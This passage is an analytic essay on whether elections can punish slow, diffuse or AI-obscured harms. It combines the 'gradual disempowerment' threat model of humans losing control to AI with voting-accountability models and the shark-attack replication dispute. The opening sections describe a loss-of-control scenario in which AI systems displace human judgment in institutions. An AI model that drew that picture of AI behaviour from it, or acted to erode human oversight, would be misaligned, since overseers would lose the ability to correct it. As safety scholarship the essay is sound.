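# Whether elections can punish slow, diffuse or AI-obscured harms

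## What an election can punish, and what gradual loss of control would ask of it

Retrospective voting is voting for or against the people in office according to how things went while they governed. It is among the simplest accounts of how elections discipline governments. Voters need to know only who held power and roughly whether life got better or worse, without reading manifestos or following debates on interest rates. If enough people vote this way, a government that must face voters again has a reason to govern well, even on matters few of them follow closely.

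The American political scientist V. O. Key made the best-known case for the idea in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966). He used opinion polls from the presidential elections of 1936 to 1960 to compare people who stayed with the party they had backed four years earlier with people who switched. Many scholars of the time thought switchers were the least informed part of the public, easily moved by a good campaign. Key found that they mostly moved towards the party whose policies fitted their own opinions, and he concluded that "voters are not fools". His polls could not show whether the opinions or the switch came first, since people may adopt a party's opinions after moving to it.

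Morris Fiorina, in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), built the idea into a theory that he could test with survey data. In his account, even party loyalty is partly a running tally, in which good and bad years under a party raise or lower a voter's opinion of it. Fiorina also contrasted Key's picture, in which voters reward and punish, with that of the economist Anthony Downs, in which voters treat the past mainly as evidence about the future. Political scientists now call these two uses of the vote sanctioning and selection. Sanctioning means punishing past conduct, so that the threat of removal shapes what officials do in office, while selection means using past results to judge whether the incumbent or the challenger would govern better. In formal models of elections, the two can lead to different votes. If a government has failed but the opposition looks no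 better, a voter focused on selection would keep the government, while a voter focused on sanctioning would remove it, because officials aren't deterred by a threat that voters never carry out.

To punish a harm in an election, voters need a result they can see and someone they can hold responsible for it. A recession or a lost war usually provides both. Gradual loss of control, which a group of AI researchers has described since 2025, might provide neither.

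### Losing influence without an attacker

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover or hostile intent, whereas most older accounts describe a power-seeking system that takes over suddenly. The paper argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example through voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas need people to make them and pass them on. This dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even where nobody designed them to be.

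AI that can replace human labour and thought removes institutions' dependence on people. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, because the machine is cheaper or faster and a rival will use it anyway. As the replacements add up, Kulveit and colleagues argue, institutions lose their reason to serve people, and AI systems may pursue, much more efficiently, goals that already suited people badly. Trouble in one domain then spreads to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural changes in turn affect the economy and politics. In their account, this ends in a loss of human influence that nobody can in practice undo. The version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning is labelled "position", meaning it is an argument and not an experimental finding.

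In their account, elections need not stop. Politicians would still formally take the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing law means, and AI systems would carry out much of the law. Officials might come to treat human judgement as a delay or a security risk. Elections could still replace ministers but would have less and less effect on what ministries do. The authors also warn that prosperity could mask the shift, since a country can grow richer while its people lose influence over it. They doubt that votes, markets and public debate could correct the problem, because these are among the systems drifting out of human control. David Duvenaud, one of the authors, went further in the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), discussing the possibility that democracy is a brief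 episode in history that began around the Industrial Revolution.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic means of getting it back. People could keep formal authority even if both conditions were met. The paper also separates loss of control from ordinary delegation, in which people remain in control as long as they can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, adds a likely middle stage in which people compete with other people who work alongside AI, before they compete with independent AI systems. If those mixed teams win on efficiency while their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued, the drift could begin while people still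 hold every job.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the political part. Visible crises draw money and experts away from slow structural problems, and each round leaves institutions less able to question the machines they rely on. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. This is a short, speculative workshop paper, and the dates follow from the model's assumptions, so only the mechanism is worth keeping in mind.

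### What critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts many of the pressures the paper describes but disputes where they lead. Even if nobody earns wages, the essay argues, people will still own the capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The likely result is that a small number of owners and officials hold extreme power. For all humans to lose power, the AI systems would have to be misaligned, pursuing aims their operators did not intend. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Rule by a few people and a loss of power by all humans may feel much the same to an ordinary voter, but if a few people hold the power, voters still have somebody to blame.

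Critics also doubt that presidents and company heads would let control slip when they could ask a truthful AI adviser what was coming. Defenders of the thesis answer that someone can easily hold formal power without real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, though he has almost no say in it. Critics reply that everyone noticed when English kings lost their power, since one was beheaded and another was deposed.

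Defenders also argue from competition. Suppose two rival teams are each made up of people and AI. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by next week. The other asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. If that condition is any handicap, the first team wins and its people are no longer in charge. The argument holds only if the handicap is large and the contest is close to winner-takes-all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts both, since only a few states and companies lead in AI and they could agree on limits.

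The objection most relevant to voting is that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond as it emerges. Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observing that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue, organise and push back, sometimes against a technology that has not yet arrived, because people act on what they believe is coming. Jedlička's historical parallels, which he offers as aids to thought rather than proof, give good reason to expect resistance, but it may not come in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may escape detection until people have already ceded authority.

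*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds briefly to the worry about gradual loss of control, pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, because their claim is about what voting could still achieve. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* reports continuing disagreement over how serious the problem is, and nothing published in 2026 has settled it.

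### Slow, thinly spread, and seen through AI

Whoever is right about where gradual loss of control would end, the harm along the way would have three properties that protect a government from punishment at elections. Each can occur without the others.

A slow harm gives voters no clear before and after to compare. Lung disease among coal miners took decades to develop, but it affected people who worked together and had strong reasons to organise.

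A diffuse harm spreads so thinly over many people that each has little reason to act. A jump in the price of petrol is diffuse in the sense that it affects nearly everyone, but voters notice it easily because it happens fast and every filling station displays the price in large numbers.

The last property concerns how voters see the harm, whatever its speed or spread. An AI intermediary is a chatbot, AI search summary or recommender that selects or rewrites what a voter learns about public affairs. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman considers what such systems could do to referendums. He expects voters to receive personally tailored arguments instead of taking part in a common debate, and he warns that simple AI summaries of complicated laws can leave people feeling informed when they are not. He also asks who could be held accountable for an argument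 that came from a machine. His essay is a warning about the future, built partly around an imagined campaign in 2029, and it offers little measurement. But it does identify the difficulty that voters who see different versions of events will struggle to agree that something went wrong.

Gradual loss of control would be slow, diffuse and obscured by AI, and these problems would compound each other. Societies usually cope with slow harms because somebody keeps records, and with diffuse ones because a campaign group or a newspaper takes them up. Many citizens now learn about both the records and the campaigns through an AI intermediary.

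### Five links from harm to correction

For an election to correct a harm of this kind, voters must notice the harm, remember it on election day, and trace it to someone on the ballot. The harm must also outweigh their other concerns, and some candidate must offer a different course. The new government must still be able to reverse what the old one did.

Suppose a ministry decides two million claims a year for disability payments, housing support and care at home. Under the Blue party, it introduces an AI system that decides 10% of claims by the end of the four-year term. The Blues win again, and by the end of their second term the system decides 50%. The Reds then win an election fought over taxes, keep the system and extend it. By the end of their term, it decides 95% of claims and drafts the yearly revision of the rules, which the minister signs. Waiting times have fallen from ten weeks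 to a day, and the number of staff able to judge a claim by hand has fallen from 6,000 to 400.

The harm is hard to notice because nothing visibly fails. Most claimants get a quicker answer, and on average perhaps a more accurate one. But no elected official or employee works out who should count as disabled any longer, and over twelve years the working definition has shifted against people whose illness comes and goes. No single year's change is large enough to make the news. A voter who asks a chatbot how the ministry performs may get a correct summary of its waiting times, drawn from reports that another AI system wrote.

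If something does go visibly wrong, voters still have to remember it when they vote. Suppose the system mistakenly cuts off home care for four hundred people in the second year of the second term, two years before the next election. The story runs for a fortnight, and the ministry apologises and restores the care.

Tracing fails differently. The Blues bought the system, the Reds extended it, a private firm maintains it, and the change that hurt a particular claimant came in a software update that no minister read. A voter could make a fair case for punishing either party.

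Even a voter who has followed all this must then weigh it against taxes, hospitals and war, because she has only one vote. If both parties mean to keep the system because it saves money, voting out the Reds and bringing back the Blues will not remove it. Voters can still sanction one of the two guilty parties, but they cannot select a better one on this issue because the candidates do not differ on it.

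Suppose a new party then wins on a promise to return decisions to people. It finds 400 qualified staff, no training programme, and rules that exist mainly in how the software behaves. For several years after a return to human decisions, claimants would wait far longer than the original ten weeks, and they would blame the new government. By the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the ministry was plainly delegating in its first term, since the minister could easily change the rules or switch the system off. By the third term the minister still has the legal power to do either, but it is doubtful that they could in practice.

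All five links must hold, so moderate weaknesses in each can make the whole chain unlikely to hold. If each link had a seven in ten chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). This figure is only an illustration. It leaves out two things that improve the odds: elections recur, so a country gets several attempts, and one dramatic scandal can help voters notice, remember and trace a harm all at once. But it also leaves out that sanctioning is meant to work in advance. The minister who signs the first contract will be careful only if she expects voters to get through every link while she or her party still has something to lose.

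The links also change over time. As a harm accumulates, it tends to become easier to notice but harder to reverse, so much depends on which change happens faster. In the hypothetical ministry, reversal was easiest at the end of the first term, when the system decided one claim in ten and hardly any voters had a reason to complain.

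## What a voter can learn from results

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have used small mathematical models to work out how sensible voters would react to a government's results, and how officials who expect that reaction would behave. A typical model has an official, a voter and a result that the voter can see, such as a growth rate. The official knows how hard she worked, but the voter has to guess how much of the result she caused. The part that the government did not cause is called noise.

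### Re-election as a reward

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) starts with an easy case without noise. Voters all want the same level of public spending and can see what the government spends. The politician prefers to overspend because he benefits personally, for instance through favours from firms with inflated contracts. Voters set a limit and re-elect him only if he stays within it.

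Even here, voters get only part of what they want. If they set the limit on private gain too low, the politician will take as much as he can for one term and leave. When his salary equals what he could earn elsewhere, the private gain they have to tolerate is the most he could take multiplied by 1 − e^(−rT), where T is the length of a term in years and r is the rate at which he discounts future income. With r at 5%, voters must tolerate 18% of the maximum when terms last four years and 26% when they last six. A higher salary strengthens their control because he has more to lose. A politician in his last term cannot be re-elected, so he takes the maximum, although Barro suggested that parties might restrain such politicians by offering them appointments afterwards. Slow harms raise the same difficulty in every term, since an official has little to fear from damage that will appear only after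 her last election.

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) added luck. In its model, the result equals the incumbent's effort multiplied by the conditions she happens to face. She sees the conditions before deciding how hard to work, while the voter sees only the result and re-elects her if it reaches a threshold.

Suppose the result is the incumbent's effort multiplied by conditions, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would give up to 0.8 units of effort to stay in office. The voter demands a result of 0.4. If conditions are 0.8, she puts in just the 0.5 units of effort she needs. If conditions are 0.5, she needs the full 0.8. In anything worse she does nothing, because keeping the job would take more effort than it is worth to her. She therefore works half the time, and the voter gets 0.2 on average. A threshold of 0.6 would yield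 only 0.15, because the incumbent would give up three times out of four. A threshold of 0.2 would also yield 0.15, because she would usually pass but do little. A voter who could see the conditions as well as the result could demand 0.8 units of effort every time and get 0.4 on average, twice as much as the best of these thresholds yields.

Ferejohn believed that the voter should keep the same threshold in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his proof. A demanding threshold in later terms makes office less valuable, which weakens the incumbent's reason to work now. The voter does better by starting strict and becoming more lenient. In their worked example, the chance of re-election starts at one half and rises towards 68%.

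Officials often have to act before they know how lucky they will be, and random noise in results then weakens their incentive to make an effort. Suppose voters judge a government by an index of how well public services treat people, and the index reflects effort plus random yearly swings with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the government is close to the score voters require for re-election, raising the index by one point increases its chance of re-election by about 8 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the same improvement would increase that chance by only about 4 percentage points, halving the electoral reward for doing better.

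Ferejohn also showed that voters can lose control of an incumbent when they want different things. Suppose the government divides benefits among three voters, and each votes to re-elect the incumbent if her own share is large enough. The incumbent needs only two votes, so she serves the two voters who ask for least. The voter left out does better by asking for less, and the others then have to lower their demands too, until everyone asks for nothing and the incumbent does nothing. Voters regain control if all three judge her by the same measure of how the whole country is doing. Economic growth can serve as such a measure, but nobody publishes an agreed national figure for how much influence people have over their institutions.

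Ferejohn's other result is that voters have less control when a defeated party can expect to return to office soon. In a two-party system, the loser of one election is likely to win a later one, so defeat is a weaker punishment than in a system with many small parties. Ferejohn assumed that rivals do not collude, and he acknowledged that his solution would fail if they could agree to take turns in office while doing little.

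### Choosing the better government

Politicians in Ferejohn's model are all alike, so the voter loses nothing by carrying out a threat to replace the incumbent. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argued that elections work better for choosing good politicians than for punishing bad performance. If candidates differ even slightly, a voter on election day has a reason to pick whoever seems likely to govern better, whatever she threatened earlier. An incumbent who expects this has less reason to fear the threat, but may still work hard to look like a good politician.

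The basic selection model has one equation, y = θ + ε. Here y is the result that the voter sees, measured against an average government. θ is the government's own contribution, which the voter wants to know, and ε is noise. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the voter's best estimate of θ is λy, where

λ = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(ε)).

Var means variance, the square of the standard deviation, so λ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between governments. Suppose governments typically differ by 1 percentage point in the growth they produce, while luck typically moves growth by 3 points. Then λ is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A voter who sees growth 2 points above average should credit the government with only 0.2 points.

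A sensible voter keeps the incumbent if the result is above average and removes her if it is below. This rule correctly identifies whether the incumbent is better than the average challenger with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√λ)/π. The voter's chance of picking the better of the two actual candidates is lower, at 1/2 + arcsin(√(λ/2))/π, because the challenger may be better or worse than average and the voter has not seen him govern.

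| Share of results due to government (λ) | Vote is right about the incumbent against an average challenger | Vote picks the better of the two actual candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 52% |

At λ = 0.1, a voter who watches a single result is right 60% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. More results help if the luck in each is independent. Four independent yearly results, each with λ = 0.1, raise the 60% to about 69%. But luck in economic growth is rarely independent across four years, because one world recession can affect several of them.

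### A decline smaller than the noise

These models assume that a government's contribution shows up in the result during its term. A slow harm barely changes any one year's result. If the index of public services falls by half a point a year while its random yearly swings remain 5 points, the decline is one tenth of the yearly noise.

A careful voter could fit a straight line to the yearly readings and test whether it slopes down by more than chance would explain. If σ is the size of the yearly noise and n is the number of readings, the standard error of the slope (its typical error) is σ × √(12/(n(n² − 1))). A common rule is to look for an effect at least two standard errors from zero. For a decline of 0.1σ a year, n(n² − 1) must be at least 4,800, which takes 17 readings, or more than four four-year terms. By the last reading, the index has fallen 8 points.

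With only the four readings of a single term, the line would slope upwards about 41% of the time even though the true trend is down. With 17 readings, the estimated slope would still pass the test only about half the time, because it varies by chance. The calculation also assumes that somebody measured the same thing in the same way for 17 years, and that each year's chance variation was independent of the last. Runs of good or bad years would make the wait longer. If the whole 8-point fall came in one year, two later readings would usually be enough to show it, provided voters had a long earlier record.

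Sanctioning does not require this much certainty, because a voter can punish a bad result without knowing what caused it. The strength of the government's incentive depends on what she compares the result with. If the race is close, a government that prevents one year's half-point decline raises its chance of re-election by about 4 percentage points. If voters compare the last year of the term with the level the government inherited, preventing four years of decline keeps the index 2 points higher and raises the chance of re-election by about 15 percentage points. This larger incentive requires voters to remember the inherited level and to know it accurately.

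Voters would also have to update their standard. Suppose they kept it at the index's average level before the decline began. After twelve years, the average would be 6 points lower. A new government that stopped the decline would still meet the old standard only about one year in nine, so voters would usually punish it for what its predecessors did. Like Ferejohn's incumbent in bad conditions, it would have little reason to try to stop the decline.

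The decline may also happen under every party, as it did in the hypothetical ministry. If its size is d, a Blue government produces θ(Blue) − d and a Red government produces θ(Red) − d. The d cancels out when the voter compares them, so even measuring it perfectly would not help her choose. She can vote against the decline only if a candidate would reduce it, and past results contain no evidence about such a candidate if nobody like that has governed.

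### Why a voter might not look

So far the voter has studied the results for free. Anthony Downs, the economist whose account of voting the previous section introduced, argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that she usually has no reason to study them. Let p be the chance that her vote decides the election, B the benefit to her if the better side wins, and c the cost of finding out which side that is. She will not bother if

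p·B < c.

Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and a better government is worth $20,000 to her. The expected benefit of her vote is then a fifth of a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, that justifies about a third of a second of reading. Political scientists use the term "rational ignorance" when people do not acquire political information because one vote almost never decides an election. The same person may spend a weekend comparing cars, because her choice decides which car she gets.

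Diffuse harms make B small for each person. If a policy costs each of 200 million adults $100 and p is one in ten million, p·B is a thousandth of a cent for a selfish voter. A voter who cares equally about everyone would count the whole $20 billion, which makes her p·B $2,000. Downs's argument is therefore much weaker for people who vote on behalf of the country. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, modelled voters who act from a sense of duty and found that a significant share of them make the effort to become informed. Some remain uninformed even when becoming informed takes almost no effort.

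Another reply is that having many voters can make up for how little each one knows. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of being right about which of two options is better, the majority is right about 58% of the time with 101 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001. With a million voters, it is almost never wrong. This is because random mistakes cancel out, leaving the small shared tendency towards the truth.

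Condorcet took the 51% as given, but Downs's argument implies that voters in a large electorate won't make the effort to reach even 51%. *Would rational voters acquire costly information?* (Martinelli, 2006) combines the two ideas. Each voter chooses how much to learn. Learning raises her chance of being right from one half to one half plus x, and a larger x takes more effort. As the electorate grows, her vote matters less, so she learns less and x shrinks towards zero. The majority's chance of being right then depends on whether the added voters make up for the smaller x.

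A large electorate can choose well even if each voter knows almost nothing, provided that the first bits of information take almost no effort to get. In Martinelli's 2003 draft, the effort a voter needs is x raised to a power, where x is the quality of the voter's information. If the power is greater than 2, a vast electorate picks the right option almost every time. If it is exactly 2, the electorate succeeds about 74% of the time in his example, and if it is below 2, the electorate does no better than a coin toss. He considered the favourable conditions reasonable, since people pick up some political news in everyday life whether they want to or not. The model also implies that elections will nearly always be very close, which makes landslides hard to explain.

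Even the first scraps of information about a slow harm probably take effort to get. A voter learns almost nothing from this year's index about a decline that takes 17 readings to establish. Someone has to assemble the record, and the voter has to find it and understand it. If even the smallest useful amount of learning takes some minimum effort, Martinelli's model predicts that nobody in a large enough electorate will learn anything. Journalists and campaigners can reduce that effort by doing the work once for everyone.

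In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese found a further problem that arises even when learning a little takes almost no effort. The main version of Martinelli's model assumes that voters start out exactly undecided. If they lean even slightly towards one option, the good outcome remains possible, but so does a bad one, in which voters learn very little and the favoured option wins whether or not it is better, because enough of them back it without checking. Its lead makes any single vote less likely to matter, so voters have little reason to learn more. Heese suggests that this may help explain why campaigns that give voters information often have small effects. They make learning easier, but people still expect that others will not bother. Where most people assume that a new system is an improvement, voters would start out leaning towards it even if it was causing slow harm.

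### Errors that voters share

Condorcet's result requires voters to make their mistakes independently, and Martinelli's model likewise gives each voter a separate private signal. Real voters often make the same mistakes. They watch the same broadcasts and trust the same party leaders, and millions may ask the same AI system the same question.

Suppose the errors of any two voters have correlation r, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always make the same mistakes. The variance of the average opinion of n voters is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one voter's opinion. This makes the average as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters, a number that approaches 1/r as n grows. With r = 0.05, a vast electorate is about as reliable as 20 independent voters, and adding another hundred million people changes almost nothing.

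If each voter is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a million voters will practically never choose wrongly. If their errors are slightly correlated (r = 0.05), they choose correctly only about 81% of the time. With the same correlation but voters who are each right 51% of the time, that falls to about 54%, barely better than a single voter. A small shared bias does the most damage when individual voters know little, as Downs and Martinelli both expect in large electorates.

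Sharing a source can also help. If everybody follows an expert body that is right 90% of the time, the electorate will be right 90% of the time, which may be far better than voters would do on their own. But when the expert body is wrong, every voter is wrong too, so adding voters cannot correct the mistake. The source's reliability matters more for harms that people cannot observe directly.

### Work that voters can see

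Officials respond to what voters can observe. In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (2007), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita describes a government that can spend on visible security measures, such as guards and airport screening, or on hidden ones, such as placing informants inside a terrorist group. Voters can reward the visible work directly, but they cannot tell how much hidden work the government did. If the government would otherwise spend less on security than voters want, it makes sense for voters to reward visible spending, and the government then spends too much on it compared with the hidden work. This can happen even if no one is foolish or corrupt.

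In the ministry described earlier, voters can see waiting times but not how many staff can still judge a claim by hand. Suppose the minister can afford either to cut waiting from three days to one or to keep 300 experienced officials in practice. Every claimant would notice a faster answer. The officials would matter only if the AI system failed or a later government wanted to change course, so voters would not reward her for keeping them. Publishing a yearly count of qualified staff might help, although she could inflate the count by certifying people who no longer handle real claims.

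*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Scott Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) presents a series of models in which more information or more rational voting sometimes improves government and sometimes makes it worse, because politicians change their behaviour when voters do. For instance, if voters learn more about one task and nothing more about another, politicians may shift effort away from the task voters still cannot see.

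*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) found that getting more effort from officials can make it harder for voters to learn which ones are worth keeping. Suppose an able minister can clear a backlog easily, while a weak one can do it only by working every weekend. If the threat of defeat is slight, only the able minister clears it, so voters learn who is able. If the threat is strong, both clear it and voters cannot tell them apart. Voters then get better results now but are more likely to keep the weak minister, who may later face a problem that hard work cannot solve. In some jobs, however, more effort makes differences in ability more obvious.

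Elections can also push officials to do what voters already believe is right. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares politicians, who face re-election, with "judges", officials whom voters cannot remove. Re-election lets the public screen and discipline politicians, but it also tempts them to follow public opinion when they know better and to neglect minorities. Suppose a minister learns that a popular AI system is slowly eroding her department's ability to overrule it. If the evidence will become public only after the election, restricting the system now may make her look out of touch, which would not worry a judge. The case for judges is therefore strongest when voters know little about a decision and its effects take years to appear, as with gradual loss of control. But that harm consists partly of voters losing influence over the people and systems that govern them,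 and giving the decision to officials they cannot remove would reduce that influence further.

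## Whether voters punish governments for things outside their control

The voter in those models tries to work out how much of a result the government caused. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that real voters do this. In *Blind Retrospection*, a 2004 working paper, and *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argued that voters in pain punish whoever holds office, even when nobody could reasonably blame the government. They called this blind retrospection. To test for it, they looked for misfortunes that no president could have caused.

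Achen and Bartels compared the presidential vote in each state over the twentieth century with an index of how dry or wet the state had been, and found that the president's party usually did worse after droughts and wet spells. They estimated that 2.8 million of the roughly 105 million people who voted in 2000 voted against Al Gore, the candidate of the party in power, because their states had been too dry or too wet.

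Achen and Bartels's most famous test used the shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. They compared Wilson's vote in the four beach counties with his vote in the rest of the state. They adjusted for how each county had voted in 1912 and for the counties around Jersey City and Newark, where party machines (local organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes) had weakened his support. Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties than this comparison predicted. Within Ocean County, they estimated a gap of about 10 points between the beach towns and similar mainland towns a few miles away.

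### Re-testing the sharks

*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2017) tests whether shark attacks in general lose votes for the president's party, using all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. It compares the vote in each affected county with that county's usual vote and with the rest of its state in the same election. The estimated average effect of an attack was a loss of 0.5 points for the president's party, with an uncertainty range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 1. One of the ten versions of this test showed a statistically significant loss, of 0.7 points. If attacks had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

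Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks matter in general. The attacks of 1916 mattered, they wrote, because shore hotels stood about three-quarters empty in high season and because people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Few other attacks had either effect. This defence preserves the New Jersey finding but narrows it. It also changes the account of voters, who now punish the government for a misfortune only if someone tells them it is the government's fault, rather than lashing out at any misfortune.

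Fowler and Hall then re-examined the New Jersey result. They listed the choices a researcher has to make, such as which counties count as affected, which had party machines and whether to leave a county out, and ran all 396 combinations. The loss was smaller than Achen and Bartels had reported in 91% of them and not statistically significant in 74%. Achen and Bartels objected that many of these combinations make no historical sense. Some count Hudson County, a district of docks and warehouses, as shark-affected shore, and others use a list of party machines drawn up for the 1960s. When they tried alternatives that fitted the politics of the time, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. Counting combinations gives foolish choices as much weight as sensible ones, so the 74% overstates how weak the result is. But Achen and Bartels already knew the result they were defending when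 they judged which choices were sensible.

The finding for the beach towns depends heavily on one borough, Seaside Park, where 90 people voted in 1916. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two after 1912. Fowler and Hall checked the boundary records and found that it had not. When they put it back, the gap between beach and mainland towns shrank from 12.8 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Correcting for other boundary changes reduced the gap to between 3 and 4 points, and it disappeared when they extended the comparison to all four beach counties.

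Achen and Bartels used archival records to argue that before 1913, people in neighboring Seaside Heights must have voted in Seaside Park, although they legally belonged to a mainland township. There was no road bridge, and the township's only polling station was more than 11 miles away by rail, with two changes of train. When Seaside Heights became a borough, Seaside Park's vote total fell and its Democratic share rose by 10 points, as would be expected if mostly Republican voters had left. Achen and Bartels have the better evidence on this point, but on the other three counties they said only that Fowler and Hall had given too few details to assess.

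The most serious problem with Achen and Bartels's estimate of how many votes shark attacks cost Wilson in New Jersey in 1916 is that it treats every county as a separate piece of evidence, although beach counties may move together for reasons unrelated to sharks. Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent fatal attack. They found a gap at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of them and a statistically significant gap in 27%, when a reliable test would find one in only 5%. Achen and Bartels replied that everybody knows coastal Texas differs from inland Texas, and that critics should name the other cause at work in New Jersey in 1916. But critics can show that the original margin of error was too small without naming that cause. However, the 593 comparisons did not adjust for local politics as Achen and Bartels did, so they probably exaggerate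 how often chance would produce the New Jersey result. Sharks may have cost Wilson a few points, but four neighbouring counties in one election cannot establish that voters generally punish governments for things outside their control.

### Football and the new elections

College football offers a cleaner test, because voters learn nothing about their senator from a game's result. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that the party in office did better in elections for president, governor and senator when the local college team had won shortly before the vote. The gain was about 1.5 points, according to a press account reproduced in *Are you ready for some smashmouth FOOTBALL?* (Gelman 2015). Chance often decides games, so areas whose team won should otherwise resemble areas whose team lost.

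Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes accepted the research design but suspected that the reported effect of college football on elections was a fluke. The games couldn't be rerun, so in 2015 they tested what else should be true if the effect were real. It should be stronger in a team's home county, in places that care more about college football, and where the incumbent was personally running again, and professional football should have an effect too. None of these predictions held, as they recount in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, written for the Journal of Politics' blog.

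Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber then joined Malhotra and Mo to re-test three findings: Achen and Bartels's on droughts and floods, the football result, and Healy and Malhotra's 2010 finding on voting after tornadoes. They wrote their analysis plan in advance and added newer data. Each finding held up on some tests and failed on others. The researchers noted that they could have made any of the three look discredited by choosing tests after seeing the results, a risk that applies to both sides of the shark dispute.

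The football estimates shrank when new elections were added, but most still pointed in the expected direction. Whether that counts as support depends on how much of the data was new. The enlarged sample covered 1980 to 2016, but the original study had already used elections up to 2006. If the true effect were zero and the original 1.5 points were a fluke, a pooled sample with about three-quarters old data would still give an estimate of around 1.1 points. Fowler and Montagnes therefore looked only at elections after 2006. Most of those estimates pointed in the opposite direction, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the original one. Graham and colleagues answered that 1980 to 1984 should also count as new, since the original study had no betting odds for those years and so could not allow for which team was expected to win. But adding betting odds to old elections does not make them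 new data, and the 2018 analysis plan had classed those years as part of the original sample.

In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Graham and colleagues conceded that the evidence that irrelevant events affect voting is weaker than earlier research suggested, but maintained that Fowler and Montagnes overstate the case against it. Fowler and Montagnes also regard the tornado and drought findings as likely false positives or overestimates. The drought finding is harder to dismiss, because a drought, unlike a lost sports match, can ruin a farmer's income.

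Evidence from outside these American elections is also mixed. Ethan Busby and James Druckman repeated an experiment in which the result of a college football game had changed approval of the president, but they found effects on only a limited set of the opinions they measured. Opinions given in a survey soon after a game may also not carry over into votes. In *Evidence for the Irrelevance of Irrelevant Events*, Müller and Kneafsey (2021) matched results in Gaelic football and hurling, Ireland's most popular sports, with general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019, and found no relationship with support for candidates. If sport does move votes, it probably moves them by much less than 1.5 points.

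### What a hurricane can teach a voter

Even solid evidence that governments lose votes because of disasters would not show that voters are foolish. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, point out that a governor does not cause a hurricane but influences how much damage it does through how well she maintains drains and plans for emergencies. A storm therefore lets voters see how well she prepared.

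Suppose two-thirds of governors prepare well for hurricanes, and half of their potential challengers would. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing about how well their governor prepared, so they sensibly re-elect every governor. After a hurricane, they can see who prepared well and re-elect only those two-thirds. A researcher would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate from 100% to 67%, even though no voter blamed a governor for the hurricane itself. If only one-third of governors prepared well, the effect would reverse, because without a hurricane voters would replace every governor, and after one they would re-elect the third who had prepared well.

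The standard model, in which sensible voters ignore disasters, works only because it treats damage as a fixed subtraction. In that model a disaster takes the same amount from a good government's results as from a bad one's, so voters can add it back and learn exactly what they would have learned anyway. Ashworth and colleagues replace this with

result = (quality − severity)^k + luck.

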